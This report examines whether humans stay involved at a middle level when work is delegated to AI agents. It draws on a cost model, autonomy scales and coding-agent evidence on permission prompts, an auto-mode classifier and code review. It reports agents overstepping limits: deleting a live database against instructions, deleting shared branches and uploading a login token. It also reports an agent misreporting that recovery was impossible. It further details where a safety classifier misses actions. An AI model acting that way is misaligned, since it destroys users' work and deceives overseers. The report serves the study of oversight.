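# What could keep humans involved at a middle level when work is delegated to AI

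## How much to hand over at once, and what could limit it

Delegation granularity is the size of the piece of work an AI system does before a person looks at it again. It matters mainly for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan a task and other software to carry it out, moving from step to step without new instructions. The deployer, meaning whoever puts the agent to work rather than the developer who made it, has to decide whether someone checks before every action, at a few points along the way, or once at the end. Many firms now face this decision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents.

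Managers have always had to decide how much to hand over to staff. Organisation theorists call the number of workers one manager can manage well the span of control. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) apply this idea to AI and ask how many agents a human expert can oversee without tiring or making too many mistakes. They think the answer depends on the goal, the field and how serious a mistake would be, so sensitive work justifies close and expensive oversight that routine work doesn't. This leaves open what happens once agents are so reliable and cheap that the firm paying for the work does best to check a whole job once or not at all. It is uncertain whether liability, insurance, professional licensing, regulation, visible errors or users' trust would keep people involved past that point.

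### One job at three sizes

A firm might ask an AI agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one, a job of, say, a hundred steps. The agent would list the old tables, design the new ones, write scripts to convert the records, test the scripts on a sample, compare the two copies, copy everything, point the website at the new database and delete the old one.

Under stepwise approval, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. The engineer on duty gets about a hundred requests. Most are trivial, such as a request to read a table, and the request to delete the old database appears in the same window with the same button.

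At the middle level, a person sets or approves subgoals or plans and checks the results between them, but does not approve each action. For example, the agent proposes six stages, and the engineer reads them, puts off the deletion by a month and lets the agent start. She checks again after the trial copy, where the comparison finds four thousand records with no postcode, and again after the full copy, but she never sees most of the commands. Each of these reviews is a checkpoint, a point where work stops until a person has reviewed it.

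Under full delegation, a person states the goal and sees at most the finished result. The engineer asks for the records to be in the new database by Monday. On Monday the website works, and she learns there is a problem with the postcodes only when parcels are returned.

In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) recount how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live production database in July 2025, despite repeated instructions restricting changes, and then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. Unlike a checkpoint, an instruction does not make an agent wait for a person's approval. Yan and colleagues regard permissions and the separation of test systems from live ones as the first line of defence, with human supervision for the decisions that remain.

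Risk also depends on more than the size of the task handed over. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, sort an agent's possible actions into twelve classes, mostly by how easily someone can undo them. Drafting an email is fully reversible, merging code partly so, and wiring money not at all. They point out that, on that measure alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read files is less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval.

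### Being present and being useful

Effective review catches errors or changes outcomes at a measurable rate, while nominal involvement means a person signs or clicks but almost never changes the outcome. A one-click approval can be either, and the two look identical from the outside and in the software's settings.

Hsu and colleagues, whose first author was formerly the acting head of the agency that supervises US national banks, propose a way to tell them apart. They grade deployed agents on five tiers, from T0, where the agent can only read or suggest, to T4, where it acts within fixed bounds with no approval at the time. At T2, a person approves every material action. To qualify as T2, a deployment needs an approval log showing that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes; having software that asks for approval is not enough. If the log shows reflexive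 acceptance, the deployment counts as T3, where the agent handles the whole task and calls for help when it needs it, however the software is configured. They suggest measuring the distribution of approval times, the edit rate and the rejection rate, and checking whether the screen shows the specific thing the action will affect. They also suggest a test in which the firm occasionally plants a harmless but materially wrong proposal among the real ones, intercepts it before it takes effect, and counts how many of these the reviewers catch.

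Testing reviewers with planted errors seems to matter more than tracking their approval rates. If an agent gets one step in ten thousand wrong, an engineer who reads every request carefully will reject about one request per hundred migrations, and her log will look much like that of a colleague who approves without reading. Short approval times are ambiguous too, because experts are quick. Planted errors would show which engineer is reading. But somebody has to invent convincing mistakes, and reviewers who know about the scheme may look harder for the plants than for anything else. Hsu and colleagues propose all this as a measurement design in a working draft circulated for comment.

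They cite decades of automation research showing that people who monitor a competent machine become disengaged and slow to step in when needed, so they don't assume that more review will fix weak review. They conclude that a well-built T4 system, which drops into a tested safe state when it fails, may be safer than a T3 system whose human fallback is unreliable. This conclusion challenges the safety argument for keeping people at the middle level.

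Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, describes a further problem he calls masking. In his worked example, an agent gets 66.7% of its outputs right and a reviewer catches 70% of the errors, so 90% of the delivered work is correct. A manager who looks only at delivered work will overestimate the agent's success rate by about 35%. Good reviewers can therefore make themselves look unnecessary. Azevedo's remedy is to record the agent's uncorrected success rate separately and base its authority on that.

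### Where products stood at the end of 2025

Of the several published scales of autonomy, the one in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bears most closely on granularity. It defines five levels by what the user does. At level 1 the user is an operator who plans and directs the work and calls on the agent when needed. At level 2 the user is a collaborator who edits the plan and shares the tasks with the agent. At level 3 the user is a consultant whom the agent asks for direction, and at level 4 an approver whom the agent contacts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. At level 5 the user is an observer with an off-switch. The terms used here correspond only roughly to this scale and to that of Hsu and colleagues.

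| | Feng and colleagues | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise approval | Level 1, operator | T2 |
| Middle level | Levels 2 and 3, collaborator and consultant | No tier of its own; checkpoint approvals appear among the controls |
| Between the two | Level 4, approver | T3 |
| Full delegation | Level 5, observer | T4 |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent can still consult its user before each action if its developer built it that way. They also propose measuring how much help an agent needs by running it alone first, then adding human involvement round by round until it passes a threshold. This gives the minimum involvement a task requires, but a product's design doesn't determine whether people will stay more involved than that.

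Staufer and colleagues used this scale to survey 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Chat assistants, which carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message, were at levels 1 to 3. The five agents that operate a web browser were at levels 4 and 5, and two of them gave the user hardly any way to step in once a task had started. On business platforms, the AI helps at level 1 or 2 while a person designs a workflow, but the finished workflow often runs at levels 3 to 5. On six of these platforms, an event such as an incoming email could start the workflow with nobody involved in the run. Agents asked for approval before riskier steps. Three developer tools asked before editing files or executing commands, and four of the browser agents asked only at steps such as logins and payments.

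By the end of 2025 the middle level was one setting among several, sometimes inside a single product. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and did not test how the agents behaved. They also included only systems capable of at least level 2, so their survey cannot show how common more tightly controlled tools were. The split in the business platforms also shows why definitions matter, since a person who approves a workflow once and lets it run a thousand times has reviewed the plan but fully delegated every run.

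### What a check costs and what it saves

The model below is this report's own numerical illustration of the trade-off behind these settings. Nobody has fitted it to data, and its prices are round figures.

A job has N steps and a review costs r. Each step goes wrong with probability p, and after an error every further step wastes w until somebody catches it. If a person checks every k steps, the job needs N/k reviews, which cost rN/k. The expected number of errors is Np. An error is as likely to fall early in the stretch between two reviews as late, so on average it spoils about half the stretch, k/2 steps. Altogether:

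cost = rN/k + Npwk/2

The first term falls as k grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

k = √(2r/(pw))

The length of the job, N, doesn't affect how often to check, except that when the interval is as long as the job, the only check comes at the end.

Suppose N is 100 steps, r is $5, p is 1% and w is $10. The cheapest interval is 10 steps, and the job costs $100, half for ten reviews and half for expected waste. If the agent improves until p is 0.01%, the cheapest interval becomes 100 steps, which is the whole job. If w then rises to $100, as it might because of liability, the cheapest interval falls to about 32 steps, or about three checks.

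| Error rate per step | Waste per step | Check every step | Check every 10 steps | One check at the end | Cheapest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $505 | $100 | $505 | 10 steps |
| 0.01% | $10 | $500 | $50.50 | $10 | 100 steps |
| 0.01% | $100 | $500.50 | $55 | $55 | about 32 steps |

(The formula counts waste twice when two errors fall in the same stretch. That hardly matters at short intervals, but with one check at the end and an error rate of 1% the true cost is nearer $370 than $505.)

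The second row matters most here. A middle level is stable if it lasts after full delegation has become both possible and cheaper. "Cheaper" has to count only the costs of review and rework, not liability or legal duties. If it counted those too, any liability or duty strong enough to preserve the middle level would also make full delegation more expensive, so no middle level could ever meet the definition. With the better agent, ten checks cost $50.50 and one costs $10. The question is whether anything would keep people doing ten checks, or even three.

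Making errors more expensive can shorten the interval, as in the third row, but it only delays the move to longer intervals unless w rises as fast as p falls. Only the product of p and w enters the formula, so a tenfold rise in w offsets only a tenfold fall in p. If the error rate falls to 0.001% while w stays at $100, the cheapest interval is 100 steps again. Keeping the original ten-step interval after the first hundredfold improvement would have required w to rise to $1,000.

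The formula treats all steps as equally dangerous, but in the migration the deletion is more dangerous than the rest, so a sensible engineer puts a checkpoint before it instead of counting steps. The formula also assumes that every check catches every error. Suppose instead that a missed error keeps wasting work until a later check finds it. A reviewer who catches half the errors, however often she checks, should then check more often than a perfect one, about every 6 steps instead of every 10 at the original prices. But reviewers may well catch less when they check more often. If one catches 20% of errors when she checks every 5 steps, 50% at every 10 and 80% at every 20, the job costs $325, $200 and $175 respectively, and the cheapest interval is about 17 steps. The best interval gets longer when frequent checking makes reviewers less attentive, and if their attention drops fast enough,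 it becomes longer than a perfect reviewer's. This argument against approving every step doesn't depend on saving money on reviewers.

### Where each force enters

Liability raises w, the deployer's own loss when an agent makes a mistake. If the harm falls on customers or passers-by, w is small and the deployer checks rarely. If a court makes the deployer pay for that harm, the deployer has reason to check more often.

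Insurance can lead a deployer to check more or less. A policy that pays for the damage lowers the w that the deployer faces, so the deployer checks less. An insurer who charges less for supervised work, or requires a human check as a condition of cover, encourages more checking.

If professional licensing rules allow only a licensed person to review the work, the cost of each review, r, goes up. With the other prices at their original values, raising r from $5 to $20 doubles the cheapest interval between reviews from 10 steps to 20, so a licence requirement that only raised the cost of review would make review rarer. Licensing protects review by setting a minimum, usually a signature on the finished work, that applies however much money skipping it would save.

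Regulation can do the same more generally by setting a ceiling on k, and some laws even require a human to make decisions about people. The great advantage of a ceiling over a price is that it does not loosen as p falls. An equally serious weakness is that legislators can easily count checks but can hardly measure the attention behind them. Regulators may also choose not to regulate. Hsu and colleagues note that the model risk guidance US banking agencies issued in April 2026 does not cover generative or agentic AI.

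Visible errors raise w when they embarrass whoever let them through. But an error that is obvious early also wastes less work, even without a reviewer, which weakens the case for a scheduled check. Under the formula, the dangerous errors are the ones that go unnoticed.

How often users check an agent depends on the error rate, p, that they believe it has. A user who still thinks the better agent errs 1% of the time will check every ten steps and pay $50.50 for a job that could have cost $10. This limit lasts only until experience corrects the user's belief. Some users may also like to decide things themselves, which would act like a negative cost of review, and that preference could last.

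Cost pressure is the push to remove human review because it takes money or time that competitors save. Here, ten checks cost $40.50 more per job than one, so a firm that does ten thousand such jobs a year pays $405,000 more than a rival that has dropped nine of the ten. A firm can also save money by keeping every check but making each one shorter. At a wage of $60 an hour, $5 buys five minutes of attention. If r, the cost of a check, falls to five cents, the cheapest interval for the better agent goes back to ten steps, with ten approvals on every job, each lasting three seconds. A firm that must keep its checks but cannot afford them has a strong incentive to shorten them this way. A ceiling on k, the number of steps between checks, therefore produces nominal involvement when combined with strong cost pressure.

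### Published models of delegation and takeover

More careful models differ from the simple one, most worryingly in how the middle level would disappear. In the formula above, the best interval lengthens smoothly as agents improve. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) predicts sudden jumps instead. It models a worker who chooses how likely she is to hand a task to the AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result. For any given verification effort, her payoff is linear in the probability of delegating, so her best choice is either always to delegate or never to. A tiny change in the AI's quality, or in her skill at spotting errors, can therefore move her from doing the work by hand to delegating it with checks, or to delegating it with none.

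They also separate the worker's interests from those of the institution that employs her, whereas the formula combines them. In their illustrative numbers, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and a failure means a loss of 6 units for the worker and 12 for the institution. On those figures, if the only choice were between working by hand and delegating unchecked, the worker would delegate once doing the task herself took more than 1.4 units of effort. The institution would lose from this at every effort level the example allows, up to 5. Review can therefore disappear even when the worker is neither lazy nor deceived. Workers who are good at verifying can come out ahead in this model because checked delegation is worthwhile for them. If that is right, the middle level may last longest among those workers. The result is theoretical, though the researchers illustrate it with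 real data.

Yan and colleagues drop the assumption that errors are independent. An agent that misreads one result acts on the misreading, so one mistake raises the chance of the next. They fitted models with and without this memory to records of coding agents at work, then compared forecasts on 78 held-back sessions containing 52 incidents. The models with memory predicted better. They call the analysis exploratory, and the incident labels are provisional. If they are right, checking at fixed intervals seems wrong, and a supervisor should look sooner after a recent mistake and leave a clean run alone. In their simulations, constant human direction gave the best final quality at the highest running cost, and constant autonomy gave the worst quality at the lowest running cost. A learned policy that switched between the two scored better overall than either. Their model also penalizes each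 handover, which discourages switching back and forth.

Azevedo asks how much work a reviewer with limited time must cover to reach a target. If an agent is right 55% of the time, a reviewer catches 65% of the errors she looks at, and the firm needs 80% of the output correct, she has to review at least 85% of it, however she allocates her time. Tomašev and colleagues observe that the need for review can also favour people, because for high-stakes work, monitoring an AI properly may make it more expensive than having a human do the job.

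### Two expectations

Whether human checks will last has long been disputed, and one camp expects competition to remove them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made an early version of this argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Some people worried about AI had proposed building only "tools", which supply information and leave every action to a human. Branwen replied that agents would beat tools commercially because they are better at acting. He said they would also become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can choose what to compute and what to learn from. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made an evolutionary argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He wrote that companies need to rely on AI more and more to keep up, and that the systems that spread furthest will be those that reach their goals with little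 human intervention, even if no one decides to remove people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, describes strong pressures to reduce human oversight "despite the potential harms".

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a serious disadvantage against firms that cede control, perhaps to the point of becoming uncompetitive, and that firms that resist this pressure are eventually replaced by those that don't. They also argue that firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once it looks likely to be automated, so competent reviewers become scarce while they are still needed. The rules can change too, since companies that gain from replacing people will use their growing wealth to influence states and public opinion. On this view, cost pressure also acts on a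 legal ceiling on k, but more slowly.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the best-known version of the contrary view, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish the invention of a method, its innovation into products, its adoption by a person or firm, and its diffusion through society. Diffusion may require changes in how firms are organised, in social norms and in law, and they argue that it is slow in safety-critical areas. Their follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, lists the "speed limits" between a capability and its economic impact, which are building the products, rearranging the work and getting through the regulation. Knowing that an agent can do the whole migration, or do it more cheaply, is little help in predicting when a hospital or a bank will let it.

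Much of the disagreement comes from the word "eventually". Kulveit and colleagues give no date by which firms with human checks must lose. The claim that there is a speed limit is about pace, so it could be true even if every firm drops its checks in the end. Someone could accept both positions and expect the checks to last twenty years and then go. Past cases can only serve as evidence if we identify which findings would count against each position.

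Evidence against the competitive view would be a trade in which full delegation has been possible and cheaper for many years, firms were free to adopt it, some did, and those that kept people at the middle level still have their customers. Those people would also have to be catching errors, because firms face little competitive pressure to remove a signature that changes nothing and costs almost nothing.

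It would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view if human review disappeared from a consequential field within a year or two of full delegation becoming possible, while the law, professional rules and the organisation of firms stayed the same. Losing review in low-stakes work wouldn't count, because they analyse highly consequential tasks separately. Review that continues on paper but no longer catches anything would count, at least where that review was the institution supposed to set the pace of delegation.

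## Coding agents, from approving commands to approving plans

Firms have more to gain from dropping human checks in software development than in most other fields, and face fewer legal barriers to doing so. Programmers need no licence, and for most software no law requires anyone to read a change before it goes live. Agents are also most active in this field. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, attributes nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public interface to software engineering. Programmers who stay at the middle level mostly do so because they find it worthwhile.

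### How a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, works inside a programmer's project, where it reads and edits files, runs commands and fetches things from the network. The programmer types a request, the agent takes a series of actions and stops, and the programmer types the next request. In Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code also stops before most actions that edit a file, run a shell command or reach the network, and waits for the programmer to approve or reject the action. (A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, which can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a disk.) This stepwise approval was the default until August 2026. Users could also ask for a plan and accept or reject it before the work began, which put them at the middle level.

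In March 2026 Anthropic added an alternative called auto mode, first as an optional preview for customers on its Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. Actions that cannot change anything, such as searching text, go through at once, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the programmer can inspect and undo those later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a second model, the classifier, which decides whether to allow it. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at length only about the actions it would block. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or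 twenty in one session, the agent has to stop and ask a person.

On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its individual and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, unless the user or an administrator had already chosen something else. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in. Anthropic said this would give administrators time to review the change, and it planned to switch the default for these customers too within about a month.

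That switch seems to have been delayed. On 22 October, Anthropic added a note to the announcement saying that enterprise administrators will get an email before auto mode becomes the default for their organisations, so evidently it had not yet become the default. Anthropic did not explain the delay in the note. Large firms therefore kept stepwise approval as the default for at least two months longer than individuals did, although any of them could have switched sooner. Administrators can also turn auto mode off for everyone in their organisation.

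### What the approvals were catching

Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that most users had stopped reading the permission prompts. It reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts carefully, but Anthropic also ran a test with planted errors.

In one study, 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor worked in a test environment. They knew that it was a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers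 refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode let through. If a tester had also answered a prompt for every command that auto mode allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

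The experiment has several limitations. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke. Developers whose own database is at risk might read more carefully, or less carefully after a year of identical prompts. The planted command was clearly dangerous, so the result may not carry over to commands that are only subtly wrong. Anthropic also designed the study, sells the product and has an interest in longer unattended runs. By its own count, teams that use auto mode ship about 25% more finished changes.

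The classifier did somewhat worse on real mistakes by agents. In Anthropic's test of 52 actions in which an agent had overstepped what an employee wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for a user who carefully approves every action. They recommended it for people who would otherwise run the agent with no checks, and for work where the safety added by careful approval doesn't justify the effort. The August announcement still advises users to review changes to production infrastructure themselves.

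Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from users who let the company analyse their data, and its safety monitoring had flagged all of them. A model graded each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, the agent did something the user had not explicitly requested that was as serious as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode the figure was 2.4%. Rates in ordinary use would be different, because these sessions had already been flagged as suspicious. Auto mode was also still optional, so users chose which mode to work in. If engineers switch to manual approval when the work is dangerous, as some say they do, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if the approvals help.

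There is good evidence that approving each step had become a formality, though it all comes from one vendor. The planted-command test matters most because only it measured whether people were catching problems.

### What experienced users do instead

Before the default changed, many users had already stopped approving each action. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. It argues that oversight doesn't require approving every action as long as people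 can intervene when it matters.

Users can interrupt an agent only if they are present. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is easy to watch, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, 17% came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If those shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to correct the agent or supply context in roughly one turn in 35. Some of the difference between new and experienced users may also arise because people who dislike working this way are unlikely to reach 750 sessions.

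Watching an agent also helps only with mistakes the user can notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways an agent can depart from what its user expected. Participants thought the failures they rated most severe were also the hardest to notice. These are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but if they are right, a user who watches the agent will mostly stop it over minor mistakes.

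Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops and sought approval before acting in 11%. These stops work like checkpoints, but the agent decides when to make them, and Anthropic concedes that it may stop at the wrong moments.

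A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), used a model to list the meaningful decisions in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and credit each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each request set off about ten actions.

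People who knew the subject delegated larger pieces of work. An expert's request led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice's, and experts' sessions succeeded more often. This fits the prediction by Huang and colleagues that checked delegation benefits people who are good at checking the most.

The 70% is an estimate based on a model's labels, and because it is an average over seven months, it can't show whether the human share was steady or falling. The researchers also excluded non-interactive use, where a script or another program starts the agent, though they acknowledge it is a substantial share of activity. Someone who starts an agent from a script makes few planning decisions while it runs, so excluding those runs probably makes the human share look larger than it is.

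### Reviewing the finished change

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before there were agents. A developer who has finished a change opens a pull request, which proposes adding the change to the shared code, and a colleague reads it and comments or approves. If people stop approving individual commands, pull request review is the next place where they might catch a mistake. It is a middle-level checkpoint when a job takes many pull requests, but a check at the end when the job takes only one.

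*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to this check. It covers a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools. The data include 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end AI was writing about 90% of them. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

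| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

Almost all of the decline was in reviews with comments. Yet the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and doubled the number they approved without comment. Because total volume tripled, the number of pull requests with a human comment probably rose by around two thirds, even though their share nearly halved. Each reviewer seems to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra work was approved without comment or not reviewed.

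The company's merge rates changed little, and the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they stress that these measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The lost reviews may not have been catching many problems, or the damage may take years to appear. The researchers consider the company an unusually favourable case, so its productivity gain is closer to an upper bound than to an average.

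Reviewers were running short of time for everything, and neither distrust of AI code nor misplaced trust in it explains the fall in human review. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those with the company's AI label were just as likely as the others to get a human review. They drew about 9% more human comments after the mandate and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. Late in the period, the company itself decided to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so that change was not a lapse by reviewers.

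*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of their pull requests without traceable AI use got a human review, a rate unchanged since early 2024, before agents were in use. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor. The exception was a group the paper calls fleet operators, presumably because they run many agents at once, whose review rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. A few very productive people may account for much of the unreviewed code, and they already got less review than their colleagues before agents arrived.

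Review looks weaker in open-source projects. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79.0% of the merged pull requests that a person and an AI wrote together received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors who owned little of the code had their joint work with AI approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while the reverse was true for work by people alone.

### Whether reviewers stop looking

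Heavy workload and habit could both explain thinner review, and Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Habituation at the Gate*. They studied 11,429 reviews made over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents in open-source projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of a reviewer's reviews and the last.

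The researchers checked several explanations other than habituation. The pull requests were not getting smaller. A reviewer's experience predicted approval and the calendar date hardly did, which counts against a general shift in attitudes. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while the rate for agent-written ones rose. The reviewers who became more approving also commented less. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation under a growing workload fits best, since reviewers who had simply learned to trust good code would presumably still inspect it just as closely.

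That last step is weak. Someone who has learned that an agent's code is usually right has good reason to inspect it less, and under the cost model people should inspect less when the error rate falls. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of whether the code improved, but it may well have, because the agents received updates during 2025. Even among the last tenth of reviews, only 42.4% were approvals, far below the 97% for permission prompts. People reading a whole change still objected or commented more often than they approved.

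A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval rose 6.1 points between early and late reviews, nearly the same as in the earlier paper. The figures are so close that the two papers may use the same reviews, which would make this a weak confirmation. The follow-up also looked for signs of habituation in the wording of reviews, with mixed results. A more sensitive method detected a drift in reviewers' style that standard text measures missed.

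### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face and Samir Passi of the research institute Data & Society argue that workload is only part of the problem, because overseeing an agent also damages the abilities that oversight needs.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow, and keeps asking for permission. The user tires and approves without reading, which these researchers and others call approval fatigue. The user also does less of the underlying work, and so is out of practice when a rare case needs a skilled person. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 as an irony of automation, and people often illustrate it with airline pilots. Mitchell and colleagues add that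 developers may train later models on users' approvals. If tired people approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, training could teach agents to produce more of them, which would make oversight even harder.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and the data on coding support some steps in its argument better than others. Testers' refusals fell from 17% to 5% within a session, which is consistent with fatigue. None of the studies above measures loss of skill over months. The reviewers He and colleagues followed wrote as many comments per month at the end as at the start, which suggests their attention was spread thinner rather than declining. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often than new ones, which is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the claim.

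Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to have authorised, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is fair, but the second is hard to assess. Individual users moved from approving to interrupting over a few hundred sessions, but nobody has measured whether they intervene well.

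A natural response is for people to review plans instead of approving commands. The gap between a 3% rejection rate and a 39% one gives this some support, and a person can read one plan per job. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree. They want designers to choose which actions need sign-off and how finely to divide them, and they recommend letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together.

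They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, which gives a reason to doubt that reading the plan is enough. An agent can do harm while carrying out a sensible plan. In one of the incidents behind auto mode, as Anthropic tells it, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of the code. The agent deleted branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A plan with the line "delete stale branches" would have looked fine. Reviewing plans catches an agent that has the wrong goal, but it does little about one that pursues the right goal recklessly. Catching that requires checking the agent's actions, and Anthropic's evidence suggests that a classifier does this better than a tired person. Plan review can also interfere with the classifier. When the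 classifier misses a harmful action, it has typically treated loose consent as real consent, and a user who approves a broad plan without much scrutiny may be giving loose consent.

### After an agent does damage

Anthropic responded to accidents with its agents by tightening control over what agents may do and, in the same step, taking people out of most of the individual decisions. Its internal log includes one agent that deleted remote branches after misreading an instruction, another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and another that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic used incidents like these to design the classifier, and by August 2026 auto mode was the default for its own staff.

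Yan and colleagues concluded from the deleted database at Replit that technical barriers should come before human supervision, which supports the same view. Once a barrier exists, it handles each action without taking anyone's time, whereas every human approval takes some, so firms have a reason to prefer the barrier even after a bad accident.

Some engineers keep a human check on risky work as a precaution, not in response to an accident. For *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's own site, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers who had adopted auto mode. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll software company Gusto, uses it for routine work but checks each step by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. He says he weighs the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, runs auto mode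 for all his coding but approves each comment himself when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request. At Garner Health, an engineering manager set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these satisfied customers, but they agree that a person should still check actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone else.

Firms can also stop employees from turning off permission prompts. Administrators at firms that use GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, have been able to do this since June 2026 (GitHub, *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls*, 2026). The setting guarantees that the prompts appear, but the experience with Claude Code suggests that this may achieve little if they are frequent.

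Reviewers have tightened sign-off too, because of the effort review takes. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most of the reviewers surveyed said they set at least one extra condition before they will look at an AI-written pull request. Evidence that a known person would maintain the code was a condition for 41.8%. About half put off very large pull requests that hadn't been split into parts, and only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria regardless of author. By asking for smaller pieces of work with a person answerable for each, the people receiving the work are in effect restoring the middle level. These are self-reports, so they don't show how often reviewers stick to their conditions when they have a full queue.

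None of these is a case of a firm adding human sign-off after an accident and then keeping it, so it is still unclear how long such tightening lasts. Firms have little reason to publish what they changed after an agent broke something, and even less to publish that they later reversed the change.

### Whether the plan level held

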